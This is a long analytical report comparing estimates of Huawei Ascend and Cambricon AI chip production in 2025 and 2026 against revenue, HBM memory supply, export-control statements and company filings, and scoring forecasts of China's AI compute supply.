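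Huawei could have shipped some chips in 2025 that it had finished in 2024, but that cannot make the official figure correct as a total. If Huawei produced only 200,000 chips in 2025, it would have needed more than 600,000 left over from 2024, and the highest estimate of everything it shipped in 2024 is 507,000.

IDC's total may not be independent of the analysts' estimates it appears to confirm. It is within 1% of SemiAnalysis's forecast, which is closer than either method can justify, especially as SemiAnalysis made the forecast with almost four months of the year left. The match could be luck, or IDC could have used SemiAnalysis's work as a guide, since outsiders cannot see how IDC builds its totals. IDC's half-year split suggests that it has data of its own. The split also fits Bloomberg's account, in which Huawei struggled to get 910Cs out for much of 2025 and then improved output considerably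 over the summer.

It is also unclear which Huawei accelerator cards IDC counted, because the press accounts do not break down the 812,000 by model. IDC puts Nvidia's shipments in China that year at 2.2 million cards, even though legal sales of the H20 stopped in April, so its count may include smaller processors. If Huawei's total includes small cards for running models, the number of 910Bs and 910Cs was lower.

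Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 chips (200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs), but it draws on the same analysts and stays close to SemiAnalysis's 910C figure, so its estimate adds no further confirmation.

### The same number of chips, different computing power

IDC's total says little about which chips Huawei shipped, and for computing power the mix matters more than the remaining disagreement over units. Bernstein's total is 13% below SemiAnalysis's. Valuing a 910B at 0.34 H100e and a 910C at 0.78, both near the middle of their ranges, gives:

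Bernstein: 350,000 × 0.34 + 350,000 × 0.78 = 392,000 H100e

SemiAnalysis: 152,000 × 0.34 + 653,000 × 0.78 ≈ 561,000 H100e

The gap grows from 13% to 30%, because SemiAnalysis has Huawei making nearly twice as many of the stronger chip.

By the same arithmetic, the computing power of the 812,000 chips IDC counted depends heavily on the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs. They equal about 566,000 H100e with SemiAnalysis's mix and 455,000 with Bernstein's even split. If Huawei made only the 300,000 910Cs that Bloomberg reported and the rest were 910Bs, the total is about 408,000. That mix is a serious possibility, because it would need 1.1 million dies, not far above Bloomberg's limit.

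Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bloomberg's mix gives a figure below that interval, even with IDC's higher total in place of Bloomberg's own. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the chips' ratings and the number of units, but its lower end leaves little room for SemiAnalysis having overestimated the 910C. IDC's published total can't be used to check whether it did.

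### A check from revenue

Sales figures can be used to check the unit count without relying on wafers, yields or shipment surveys. The Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* reported that Huawei's AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025. The figure is unaudited and came from unnamed people, and Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026) repeats it without confirming it separately.

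Dividing the revenue by 812,000 gives about $9,200 per chip, while dividing by 200,000 gives $37,500. The higher price is hard to believe because Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100 and H200 sold for about $25,600 on average in 2025, and both Ascends are weaker.

The $7.5 billion might include server hardware as well as chips. Epoch AI cites one cost breakdown in which a complete H100 server sold for about 38% more than the eight processors inside it. Removing a premium of that size lowers the price to about $27,000 per chip if there were 200,000 chips, which is still slightly more than the price of an H100.

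What the revenue supports instead depends on the price that Huawei charged:

| Assumed average price | Where the price comes from | Chips that $7.5 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $8,510 | Cambricon's Siyuan 590, 2025 | 881,000 |
| $11,400 | Nvidia's H20, 2025 | 658,000 |
| $16,000 | Ascend 910B, as quoted by Blablová and Rahman | 469,000 |
| $25,600 | Nvidia's H100 and H200, 2025 | 293,000 |

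All four results are above 200,000, but only the one using the lowest price reaches 800,000, and that price is for a weaker chip. If Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000 H100e is right, Huawei was charging about $14,000 per H100e during a shortage, less than half the nearly $33,000 that its domestic rival Cambricon was charging.

Part of this discrepancy may come from chips that Huawei kept. Bloomberg's sources said it had reserved about 100,000 910Cs for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. If those chips brought in no revenue, and IDC counted them anyway, the average price of the remaining 712,000 rises to about $10,500. That is still low for a year in which most of the chips were supposedly 910Cs. The price would make more sense if the mix contained more 910Bs than SemiAnalysis thinks, or if IDC's total includes cheaper cards. Revenue is therefore good evidence against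 200,000 but only weak evidence for 800,000. Revenue alone would suggest a total between 450,000 and 900,000.

### What the official figure may have counted

The Commerce Department's number was too low by a factor of about four as a total for Ascend output, but it may have been reasonable if it covered only some of those chips. Epoch AI suggests that the department counted only chips from China's "indigenous supply chain", and Lutnick did speak of what China itself could make. JP Morgan's estimate for SMIC makes this plausible. If Huawei had put all 600,000 to 650,000 of those dies into 910Cs and 75% of the packages had worked, it would have had 225,000 to 244,000 working chips. JP Morgan's eight-month lag would have pushed some of those into 2026, leaving around 200,000 or fewer for 2025.

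This reading works for domestic logic dies but not for wholly domestic chips, because the chips needed foreign HBM, as Chinese makers had shipped hardly any. It also depends on counting 910Cs, since the same dies would have made 450,000 or more 910Bs. Patel and colleagues gave a much higher estimate of SMIC's production than JP Morgan did, enough for "1M 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs" if Huawei had had the memory. On their figures, even a strictly domestic count would be far above 200,000.

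If the department did leave out the TSMC dies, it probably knew about them, since government officials had told CSIS about more than 2 million of them months before the hearing. It may have excluded them because Huawei could not replenish the stockpile and it thought lawmakers wanted to know whether controls were limiting what China could produce. But Kessler's sentence did not mention any exclusion, and anyone hearing it would have taken 200,000 to be Huawei's supply for the year.

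Kessler's figure of 200,000 could also be a count of one model, the 910C. Bloomberg reported that earlier in 2025 Huawei had told customers it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, and US officials might well have heard this. But Kessler spoke of capacity for Ascend chips in general, and the 910Cs that Huawei was keeping for itself would have brought its capacity for that model alone to about 300,000. The two round numbers could also match by chance.

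An error about yield explains much less of the gap. If the department assumed that 20% of SMIC's dies worked, as CSIS had heard, the true share would have to be about 80% for yield alone to raise the estimate from 200,000 to 812,000. Nobody has suggested a yield that high for SMIC. Mizuho reached more than 700,000 chips with a yield of 30%. Output also depends on how many wafers SMIC allocates to Ascend chips. At 16 good dies per wafer and 75% packaging yield, 200,000 910Cs take about 2,800 wafers a month. That is 14% of SMIC's 7-nanometre production at the rate CSIS reported and 6% of the 45,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expected by the end of 2025. Huawei could have made more Ascends by using wafers meant for its phone chips.

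The case for a policy motive rests on how the estimate later changed. In June, when the administration was defending its restrictions, the 200,000 figure served as evidence that they were working. In December, the administration decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, summarising a Bloomberg report, reports that officials concluded Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. That is at least ten times the June figure, though for the following year, and it supported the argument that restricting American chips would only give Huawei the market.

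Both numbers suited the policy of the moment, but that is only circumstantial evidence that policy shaped them. The higher one comes from a single unnamed person, and officials could have learned a good deal between June and December, since Huawei published a three-year chip plan in September and Bloomberg reported its production targets. *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025) reports that Kessler, in the same testimony in which he gave the low figure, told the subcommittee to avoid "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly. Two days earlier David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had said that China was only three to six months behind. If the administration had been trying to make China look weak, its officials' statements would have been more consistent with that aim.

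The explanation that fits the evidence best is that officials counted only 910Cs with Chinese-made logic dies. That would give about the right number without assuming a large mistake. The officials' motives might help explain why they presented such a narrow figure without its qualifications. This remains a guess unless the department publishes its method.

### "Double the highest public estimates"

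The low figures still influenced the debate in December 2025, months after the case for higher ones was published. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argued that Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls. To show that the argument did not depend on a low estimate, McGuire included an aggressive scenario in which Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which the article described as "double the highest public estimates".

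By June, the Wall Street Journal had reported a figure of more than 800,000 for Huawei's 2025 output, and SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000 in September. Mizuho and Bernstein both published figures of 700,000 or more.

McGuire's scenarios consist entirely of 910Cs, with 400,000 in the central case and 800,000 in the aggressive one, so the claim might have referred to that model alone. It would then be closer to being true, because 800,000 is 2.3 times Bernstein's figure for the 910C and 2.7 times Bloomberg's, though only 1.2 times SemiAnalysis's 653,000. But it is doubtful that this was the intended comparison, because the estimates McGuire lists refer to AI chips in general.

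A mistake over dates seems to explain part of the problem. McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025 because of the memory shortage. Patel and colleagues' range of 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs was for 2026, when they expected Huawei to have used up its foreign HBM and to depend on Chinese memory. Their forecast for 2025 was 805,000. The article is easy to misread because one sentence compares output "this year" with output "in 2025" as though they were different years. Using the 2026 range for 2025 turned the most detailed high estimate into one of the low ones and made 400,000 look like the top of the range of estimates.

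McGuire's central scenario of 400,000 chips has an R of 0.49 against IDC's count. It does somewhat better in computing power because McGuire assumes every chip is a 910C, which makes the total worth about 312,000 H100e, or 0.59 of Epoch AI's estimate for the year. The plan reported by the Financial Times also came to 400,000 chips, but most were 910Bs, and together they would have been worth only about 180,000 H100e. McGuire's aggressive scenario is worth about 624,000 H100e, 18% above Epoch AI's estimate. McGuire presented it as an extreme assumption, but it was much closer to the later figures than the central scenario was.

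The article's conclusion about 2025 still holds despite the error, because McGuire had also tested it against the higher number. In the aggressive scenario, Huawei produced about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia, compared with under 3% in the central one. Scaling the 5% down to Epoch AI's estimate gives roughly 4%, so Huawei was still a long way behind even though it made about twice as many chips as McGuire thought likely.

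## Forecasts of China's 2026 supply

Huawei built its 2025 chips largely with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese firms had stockpiled before US controls on it took effect at the end of 2024. Forecasts for 2026 depended on guesses about how long that memory would last and what Huawei would do once it ran out. They ranged from 250,000 Ascend chips to "a few million".

### A forecast built on memory

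The lowest forecast came from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis in September 2025. It is also the easiest to check, because they laid out the steps. They started from their count of 13 million foreign HBM stacks, 11.4 million of which came directly from Samsung. At eight stacks per 910C, that gives:

13 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million 910Cs

They expected this stock to run out around the end of 2025. From then on Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, which had shipped very little HBM. They thought CXMT could make about 2 million stacks in 2026:

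2 million ÷ 8 = 250,000 910Cs

Their published range for 2026 was 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends, roughly a third of the 805,000 they forecast for 2025. The supply of logic dies hardly affected the result, because they thought Huawei had enough to make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it could find memory for all of them. An error of one million stacks in their memory estimate would therefore change the total by 125,000 chips.

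Patel and colleagues described several ways their forecast could be wrong. They assumed no smuggling, and said that smuggled HBM would raise the number. They also said CXMT could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of its wafer capacity, but had not yet installed the equipment to convert its production lines. They considered whether Huawei might use slower memory, such as the GDDR in graphics cards or the LPDDR in phones, but rejected this as unsuitable for leading language models and for serving models on a large scale.

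### Huawei's plan and Washington's number

Bloomberg's report on Huawei's plans, from the same month, suggested the opposite. Its sources said Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and use up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. At two dies each, the 910Cs would need 1.2 million. The other 400,000 dies would make 400,000 single-die 910Bs or 200,000 of the new two-die Ascend 950s, for a total of 800,000 to 1 million chips. But if the plan left out packaging losses and only 75% of packages worked, the 600,000 910Cs would use all 1.6 million dies. The report is therefore consistent with anywhere from 600,000 to 1 million chips.

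In December 2025, US officials reportedly gave an even higher estimate of "a few million" 910Cs. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the memory supply, but it is close to the number SemiAnalysis thought Huawei's supply of logic dies would allow. The officials may have based their estimate on logic dies without accounting for memory.

### The evidence for 1.5 million chips

The most detailed estimate of Huawei's actual 2026 production is from a September study by Epoch AI, which puts it at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI went through Huawei's memory sources one at a time and assigned each to the chip it fits. In the last column below, a 950 counts as about 0.51 H100e and a 910C as 0.79.

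| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Memory other than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM left over from 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Against this total, the forecasts score as follows.

| Forecast for 2026 | Ascends | R (forecast ÷ 1.5 million) |
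|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 0.17–0.20 |
| Bloomberg on Huawei's plan, September 2025 | 600,000–1 million | 0.40–0.67 |
| US officials, December 2025 | "a few million" | at least 1.3 |

These scores are provisional because Epoch AI published its estimate with more than three months of the year left and expected the 950DT to reach mass production only in the second half. The estimate also rests partly on Huawei's own plans, since its figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a Tom's Hardware report of what Huawei intended to ship. Epoch AI notes that its total is close to the 1.5 million Ascends that Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. But the planned 950PRs make up half of Epoch AI's total, and the other half comes from a model with several uncertain inputs, so the match may be partly luck.

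Huawei's expected revenue provides a separate check. Reuters, following the Financial Times, reported that the company expected its AI chip revenue to rise by at least 60% in 2026, to about $12 billion. If Huawei made only 300,000 chips, it would have to earn $40,000 from each. That is roughly Epoch AI's figure for the price of Nvidia's B300, which does nearly seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic as Huawei's 950. SemiAnalysis's forecast is therefore almost certainly too low.

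The same $12 billion in revenue only loosely supports the estimate of 1.5 million chips, since it works out at $8,000 per chip, compared with about $9,200 in 2025 on IDC's count. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other chips, which looks too low for a 910C. Either Huawei is selling fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks, or it is keeping some for its own cloud, or its revenue will exceed $12 billion. Revenue fits the estimate better when measured against computing power. If Epoch AI is right about both years, Huawei would earn about $13,600 per H100e in 2026, compared with about $14,200 in 2025.

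Huawei's public remarks reveal little about how many chips it is making. *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian summary of a report in The Register, reports Eric Xu of Huawei as saying that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to Huawei's own data. But Nvidia has sold so few chips legally in China this year that 300,000 Ascends would probably have been enough to outsell it. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand, but this would be true at almost any level of output.

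### The chip without HBM

About 60% of the chips missing from SemiAnalysis's forecast are Huawei Ascend 950PRs. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same compute dies. The 950PR has slower memory and suits prefill (reading the prompt), while the 950DT has faster memory and suits decode (writing the answer).

Huawei has not published enough to establish what kind of memory the 950PR uses. Epoch AI thinks it resembles LPDDR, for several reasons. The chip was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made plenty of LPDDR but too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips. Its bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the 910C. In a purported photograph of the chip, what look like memory modules sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. Epoch AI also says CXMT may have designed something between LPDDR and HBM for Huawei. A Bloomberg story in The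 Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), reports that the 950 is Huawei's first AI accelerator to use memory of its own design, which is consistent with both possibilities.

Patel and colleagues considered this substitution but misjudged it. They seem to have asked whether a chip with slower memory could replace a 910C. Huawei instead designed a chip for the part of the job that needs less bandwidth, and kept its scarce HBM for the rest.

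The limits of that solution show up in the formula used earlier for attainable speed. At 50 operations per byte, a realistic load for decode, the memory of a 950PR can feed only 80 trillion operations per second:

50 × 1.6 terabytes per second = 80 trillion

A 910C reaches 160 trillion operations per second and Nvidia's H20 reaches 200 trillion. At 1,000 operations per byte, which is within the range for prefill, the 950PR reaches its full 1,000 trillion and is more than three times as fast as the H20. A Chinese company that bought only 950PRs would process prompts quickly but generate answers slowly. SemiAnalysis's doubts about slower memory were therefore reasonable for a chip that has to do both.

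### How long the foreign memory lasted

The rest of the shortfall comes from foreign HBM, which on Epoch AI's figures was not gone by the end of 2025. Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million stacks and assumes that 80% went to Huawei. It then subtracts what Huawei used from late 2024 to the end of 2025, which it puts at 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. A 910B has half the memory of a 910C, or four stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages worked:

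Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks

Used: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

Left: 2.8 million stacks × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000 910Cs

Epoch AI adds another 150,000 910Cs because it thinks HBM smuggled in 2025 was used in that year's chips, leaving part of the stockpile for 2026. This brings its 2026 estimate to 430,000.

The remainder of 280,000 is the difference between two large numbers, so small changes in the inputs change it a lot. It would fall to 150,000 if Huawei got 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, or to 215,000 if 75% of packages worked.

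The stockpile's starting date matters even more. Epoch AI describes the 13 million stacks as a stockpile from the last few months of 2024, so it doesn't subtract the stacks used in Ascends that Huawei made earlier that year. But Patel and colleagues dated only 7 million of the stacks to the final month before the controls. Some of the others may have arrived earlier and gone straight into 2024's chips. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 include about 300,000 910Bs and 40,000 910Cs that it left out of the subtraction. If all of them drew on the 13 million, Huawei used another 1.9 million stacks and had enough left for only about 90,000 910Cs. In that case, SemiAnalysis was nearly right about when the stockpile would run out.

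The smuggling figure is weaker still, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. Epoch AI took the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly supplied restricted HBM to China and counted everything above their normal sales as smuggled HBM. It then converted that revenue to memory at $15 per gigabyte and assigned 80% of the memory to Huawei. Patel and colleagues, who had exposed the same trade, believed it had stopped by September 2025 but thought there could be other sources.

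One reason to think Huawei kept making 910Cs in 2026, even though a newer chip was available, is that it had little other use for most of the memory stockpile. Most of the stockpile consists of 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2E, an older generation. The 950DT needs faster memory, with at least 24 gigabytes in each of its four positions.

SemiAnalysis's forecast is too low even if much of this is wrong. If Huawei made no 910Cs at all in 2026, got no smuggled memory and shipped only half of the planned 950PRs, it would still make 615,000 chips, twice the top of SemiAnalysis's range. Assuming only that there is no smuggling removes the 230,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to smuggled memory, which leaves 1.27 million, still far above the range.

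The substitution and the leftover memory look equally important in computing power. The 950PRs outnumber the chips with foreign HBM by 750,000 to 510,000, but each group provides about 380,000 H100e because a 910C does more 8-bit arithmetic than a 950.

### Where the memory limit held

SemiAnalysis's forecast for Chinese HBM has held up well so far. It expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI now estimates enough for 240,000. The two figures are not independent, because Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's production from SemiAnalysis. They also count different chips. SemiAnalysis counted 910Cs, which need 128 gigabytes each, and Epoch AI counted 950DTs, which need 96, so Epoch AI's estimate implies less memory in total.

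The forecasts also depend heavily on timing. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Those two assumptions cut its estimate by a factor of four. If CXMT expanded early in the year, Huawei could have far more than 240,000 chips with Chinese memory.

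Patel and colleagues were also right that Huawei could not expand its output of chips with HBM. Epoch AI's estimate includes 750,000 such chips in 2026, compared with about 800,000 in 2025. They contain about 86 million gigabytes of HBM, down from 90 million. All of the growth in Huawei's output came from the 950PR, which has slower memory. Without that chip, Huawei's output would have been worth about 500,000 H100e, slightly less than the 530,000 of the year before.

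As a result, computing power grew more slowly than the number of chips. Output rose by 88% in units, from 800,000 to 1.5 million, but by 66% in H100e. The average Ascend's computing power fell from 0.66 to 0.59 H100e, even though Huawei launched a new generation that year. The effect is stronger for memory bandwidth, since the 950PRs make up half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate but supply only about 31% of the bandwidth.

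The new chip also explains how Huawei could exceed the number of dies in Bloomberg's report. All 1.5 million chips have two logic dies each, for a total of 3 million, nearly double the maximum of 1.6 million given by Bloomberg's sources. But the 950's dies are about 40% smaller than the 910C's. By area, the 3 million dies equal about 2.1 million of the older ones, which is 34% above the maximum. Bloomberg's sources overestimated 910C production, at 600,000 chips against Epoch AI's figure of 430,000. Huawei seems to have shifted production towards the 950 more than the sources expected.

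Prices suggest that parts were still scarce in the autumn. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were in tight supply, according to The Straits Times. It did not identify the components, but the 950DT is the version that needs fast memory. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which would take half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

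### The H200s that were supposed to arrive

Erich Grunewald, a researcher on AI chips and export controls, forecast that China would acquire total computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, excluding rented capacity, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would come from legally imported H200s and about 25% from Ascends made in China. Smuggled chips and Ascends with dies from foreign foundries would supply the rest.

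A B300 does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the forecast comes to roughly 800,000 H100e, with an interval of 375,000 to 1.5 million. The H200 share would be about 480,000 chips. The Ascend share would be about 200,000 H100e, or 255,000 910Cs. This is within SemiAnalysis's range because Grunewald also thought that a shortage of HBM would limit Huawei's output. The Ascend forecast has an R of 0.23 against Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100e.

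Forecasters had some reason to expect a large number of H200s. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, an essay on the new US rule, cites a CNAS estimate that the rule's cap would permit sales of about 900,000 H200-equivalents. But sales could fall short of the cap, and both governments hindered them. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports that by early February the US State Department was pushing for tighter rules and a national security review before customers received licences. Beijing was considering a requirement that companies buy Chinese chips with every H200 order.

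H200 deliveries to China started only in the summer. Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026) reports that Kessler of the US Commerce Department disclosed in mid-July that the chips had begun to arrive in very limited numbers. According to Caixin, they brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July, so if Caixin's figure refers to that quarter, H200 sales to China were below $1 billion.

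Even Nvidia's own outlook for the quarter to 25 October included no revenue from data-centre chips in China, although shipments had already begun, as *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported in August. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, that quarter, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story citing a November earnings call. On the call, Colette Kress, who had just replaced Huang as interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but she did not explain why.

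At $25,600 each, Epoch AI's average price for the H100 and H200 in 2025, the $2.4 billion would buy about 94,000 chips, or about 75,000 if Nvidia's customers also paid the 25% tariff that Washington attached to the sales. Allowing for the most that could have arrived in the previous quarter, the total up to late October is between 75,000 and 130,000 H200s. This is consistent with Reuters' sources, who said that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and Washington had approved ten buyers.

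On the evidence so far, Grunewald's 480,000 is therefore about four to six times too high. The forecast for total supply is more accurate than the forecast for either of its main parts. Not counting any smuggled chips, Huawei's estimated output and the delivered H200s together come to about 1 million H100e, which is well inside the 90% interval. But Grunewald expected H200s to supply more than twice as much computing power as Chinese-made Ascends, and they have supplied perhaps a tenth as much. The H200 forecast was too high and the Ascend forecast too low, so the errors partly cancel out in the total.

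China's reluctance to import H200s is also some evidence against SemiAnalysis's forecast. In September 2025, when Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the H20, Patel and colleagues predicted that it would drop this policy as soon as Huawei ran out of HBM. They allowed that Beijing might be bargaining for a better chip, but when Washington offered the much better H200, Beijing restricted that too. Beijing might have done so at any level of Huawei's output, but the restriction is easier to explain if Huawei was making 1.5 million chips than if it was making 300,000.

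The H200 count could still change before the end of the year. About 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because at $25,600 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $15.4 billion, more than six times what Nvidia said it had sold to China in the quarter. Nvidia or its suppliers may still own the chips, middlemen may have bought them through sales that Nvidia records under another country, or the sources may have given the size of an order rather than the number of chips in Hong Kong. If the chips exist and Beijing lets them all in during December, China will have received roughly 700,000 H200s in 2026, and Grunewald's forecast will have been about 30% too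 low.

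## Cambricon and smaller chipmakers: estimates against company filings

Cambricon is much smaller than Huawei, but as a listed company it publishes how many units it makes and sells. This makes its accounts the best available test of the methods analysts also use on Huawei. Cambricon's main data-centre product is the Siyuan 590, which SMIC manufactures.

Cambricon's annual report for 2025, *2025年年度报告* (2026), came out in March 2026 and includes a table of "chips and boards". Cambricon's *2024 年年度报告* (2025) has the same table for 2024.

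| Pieces | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 25,042 | 127,673 |
| Sold | 38,941 | 117,436 |
| In stock at year-end | 851,666 | 857,057 |

Nearly all of Cambricon's stock of 857,057 pieces must be products it had written down or cheap "edge" chips, the small ones meant for other devices. Data-centre chips sell for tens of thousands of yuan, but at the end of 2023, when Cambricon held about 871,000 pieces, it valued its entire inventory at 99 million yuan, or at most 114 yuan (about $16) a piece. Counting edge chips together with data-centre chips is therefore misleading. If all 857,057 pieces were counted as accelerators, they would outnumber all the chips IDC estimates Huawei shipped in 2025.

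### Removing the edge chips

To isolate the Siyuan 590, Epoch AI starts with 2024. It treats all 25,042 pieces made that year as 590s and assumes that Cambricon sold every one. The other 13,900 pieces sold must then have been edge chips from the old stock. Edge products brought in 6.54 million yuan:

6,540,000 ÷ 13,900 ≈ 471 yuan per edge chip

Epoch AI applies the same price to the 3.39 million yuan of edge revenue in 2025:

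3,393,000 ÷ 471 ≈ 7,200 edge chips

117,436 − 7,200 ≈ 110,200 Siyuan 590s

The 2025 result barely depends on the price of an edge chip. Halving the price would double the number of edge chips and put the number of 590s at 103,000. If Cambricon sold no edge chips, the total would be 117,436. The main remaining risk is that some of the data-centre products were older boards.

The 2024 figure is less certain, because the accounts do not show that every piece made was a 590 or that Cambricon sold them all by December. Epoch AI cross-checks it against outside reports that ByteDance, widely thought to be Cambricon's largest customer, bought about 20,000 590s. That is 80% of 25,042, close to the 79% of revenue that came from the largest customer. The match is weaker evidence if the 20,000 was itself calculated from the revenue share.

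Dividing data-centre revenue by these counts gives an average price per chip of about 46,600 yuan ($6,380) in 2024 and 58,800 yuan ($8,510) in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that the price rose because ByteDance had received a steep discount in 2024, but the accounts don't support this very well. The largest customer that year paid 930 million yuan, or about 46,500 yuan for each of 20,000 chips, and the remaining data-centre revenue comes to about 46,900 yuan for each of the other 5,000. The end of a discount would also have raised Cambricon's gross margin on data-centre products, which instead fell from 56.7% to 55.2% as its cost per chip rose by 30%.

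Perhaps the chips became more expensive to make, or Cambricon sold more of them inside complete servers. The 2024 count could also be too high. At the 2025 price, Cambricon's 2024 data-centre revenue equals the revenue from only about 19,800 chips.

### How the estimates scored

The table compares each estimate for 2025 with Epoch AI's 110,200 and with the 117,436 pieces of all kinds that Cambricon sold.

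| Estimate for 2025 | Figure | What it counts | R (590s) | R (all pieces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 116,000 | cards shipped | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Goldman Sachs, as quoted by Tom's Hardware | 142,000 | chips made | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| Goldman Sachs, as quoted by Wccftech | 145,000 | chips shipped | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| JP Morgan | 25,000–30,000 | large chips, at the wafer stage | 0.23–0.27 | 0.21–0.26 |

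IDC's estimate was the most accurate, but it may have been based on Cambricon's own figures. Khaleej Times carried it on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks after Cambricon's annual report came out. IDC's total is also closer to the number of all pieces sold than to the number of 590s, as one would expect if IDC had rounded a figure from the company. The outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 chips that Epoch AI cites for 2024 may also have come from company data, because Cambricon had published its own figure of 25,042 in April 2025.

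Both Goldman Sachs figures are real forecasts, since they date from before the year's results. The bank forecast Cambricon's 2025 production at 142,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*, which is only 11% above the 127,673 pieces Cambricon made. It forecast shipments of 145,000, according to Wccftech's *Goldman Sachs Forced To Chase After China’s NVIDIA Cambricon*, which is 32% above the number of 590s sold.

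Cunningham (2026) wrote in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, published in the newsletter Tech Buzz China, that Cambricon had shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025. The article appeared more than four months after the company published the actual number. Cunningham named no source, but the figure is identical to Goldman's forecast.

JP Morgan's estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 chips, reported by 3DTested, looks like the worst of the group, at about a quarter of the true number. Part of the gap arises because the bank counted only the large chips that SMIC would produce for Cambricon in 2025, before packaging. Cambricon already had many chips on the way. Its inventory grew 18-fold during 2024 to 1.77 billion yuan, mainly because contractors were still processing its goods. At the 2025 cost of about 26,300 yuan per chip, that inventory was worth as much as 67,000 finished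 chips. Adding JP Morgan's estimate gives 92,000 to 97,000, which is much closer to what Cambricon sold. The bank may therefore have been roughly right about new wafers, though its figure is far too low as an estimate of deliveries.

ChinaTalk estimated that Cambricon had sold 170,000 chips to date. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 and 2025 total about 135,300, so R is 1.26. ChinaTalk may have included older models or chips sold in early 2026. It may also have relied on Goldman's forecast of 145,000, since adding the 25,042 chips made in 2024 gives almost exactly 170,000.

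Epoch AI also cites SemiAnalysis for the claim that all of Cambricon's 2024 revenue came from the 590. This claim supports the derivation, but it is not a unit count that can be scored for accuracy.

Even with an exact chip count, the computing power Cambricon supplied would be uncertain, because sources imply different speeds for its 590 chip. Epoch AI rates the 590 at 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.26 H100e, so the 2025 chips equal about 28,500 H100e. But a slide attributed to a Cambricon co-founder gives a 16-bit rating of 345 trillion. Doubling that to get an 8-bit rating, as Epoch AI does for Huawei's chips, would raise the total to about 38,400 H100e.

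### What revenue alone would have shown

Epoch AI describes its Cambricon model as revenue-based, but the model starts from the company's unit counts, so it does not test whether revenue alone gives an accurate estimate. A fairer test uses only the audited data-centre revenue for 2025, 6.48 billion yuan, and a price an outsider could have known.

| Assumed price per chip | Where the price comes from | Chips in 2025 | R |
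|---|---|---|---|
| 46,600 yuan | Cambricon's 2024 average | 139,000 | 1.26 |
| 60,000 yuan | Low end of market prices reported in September 2025 | 108,000 | 0.98 |
| 80,000 yuan | High end of the same range | 81,000 | 0.73 |

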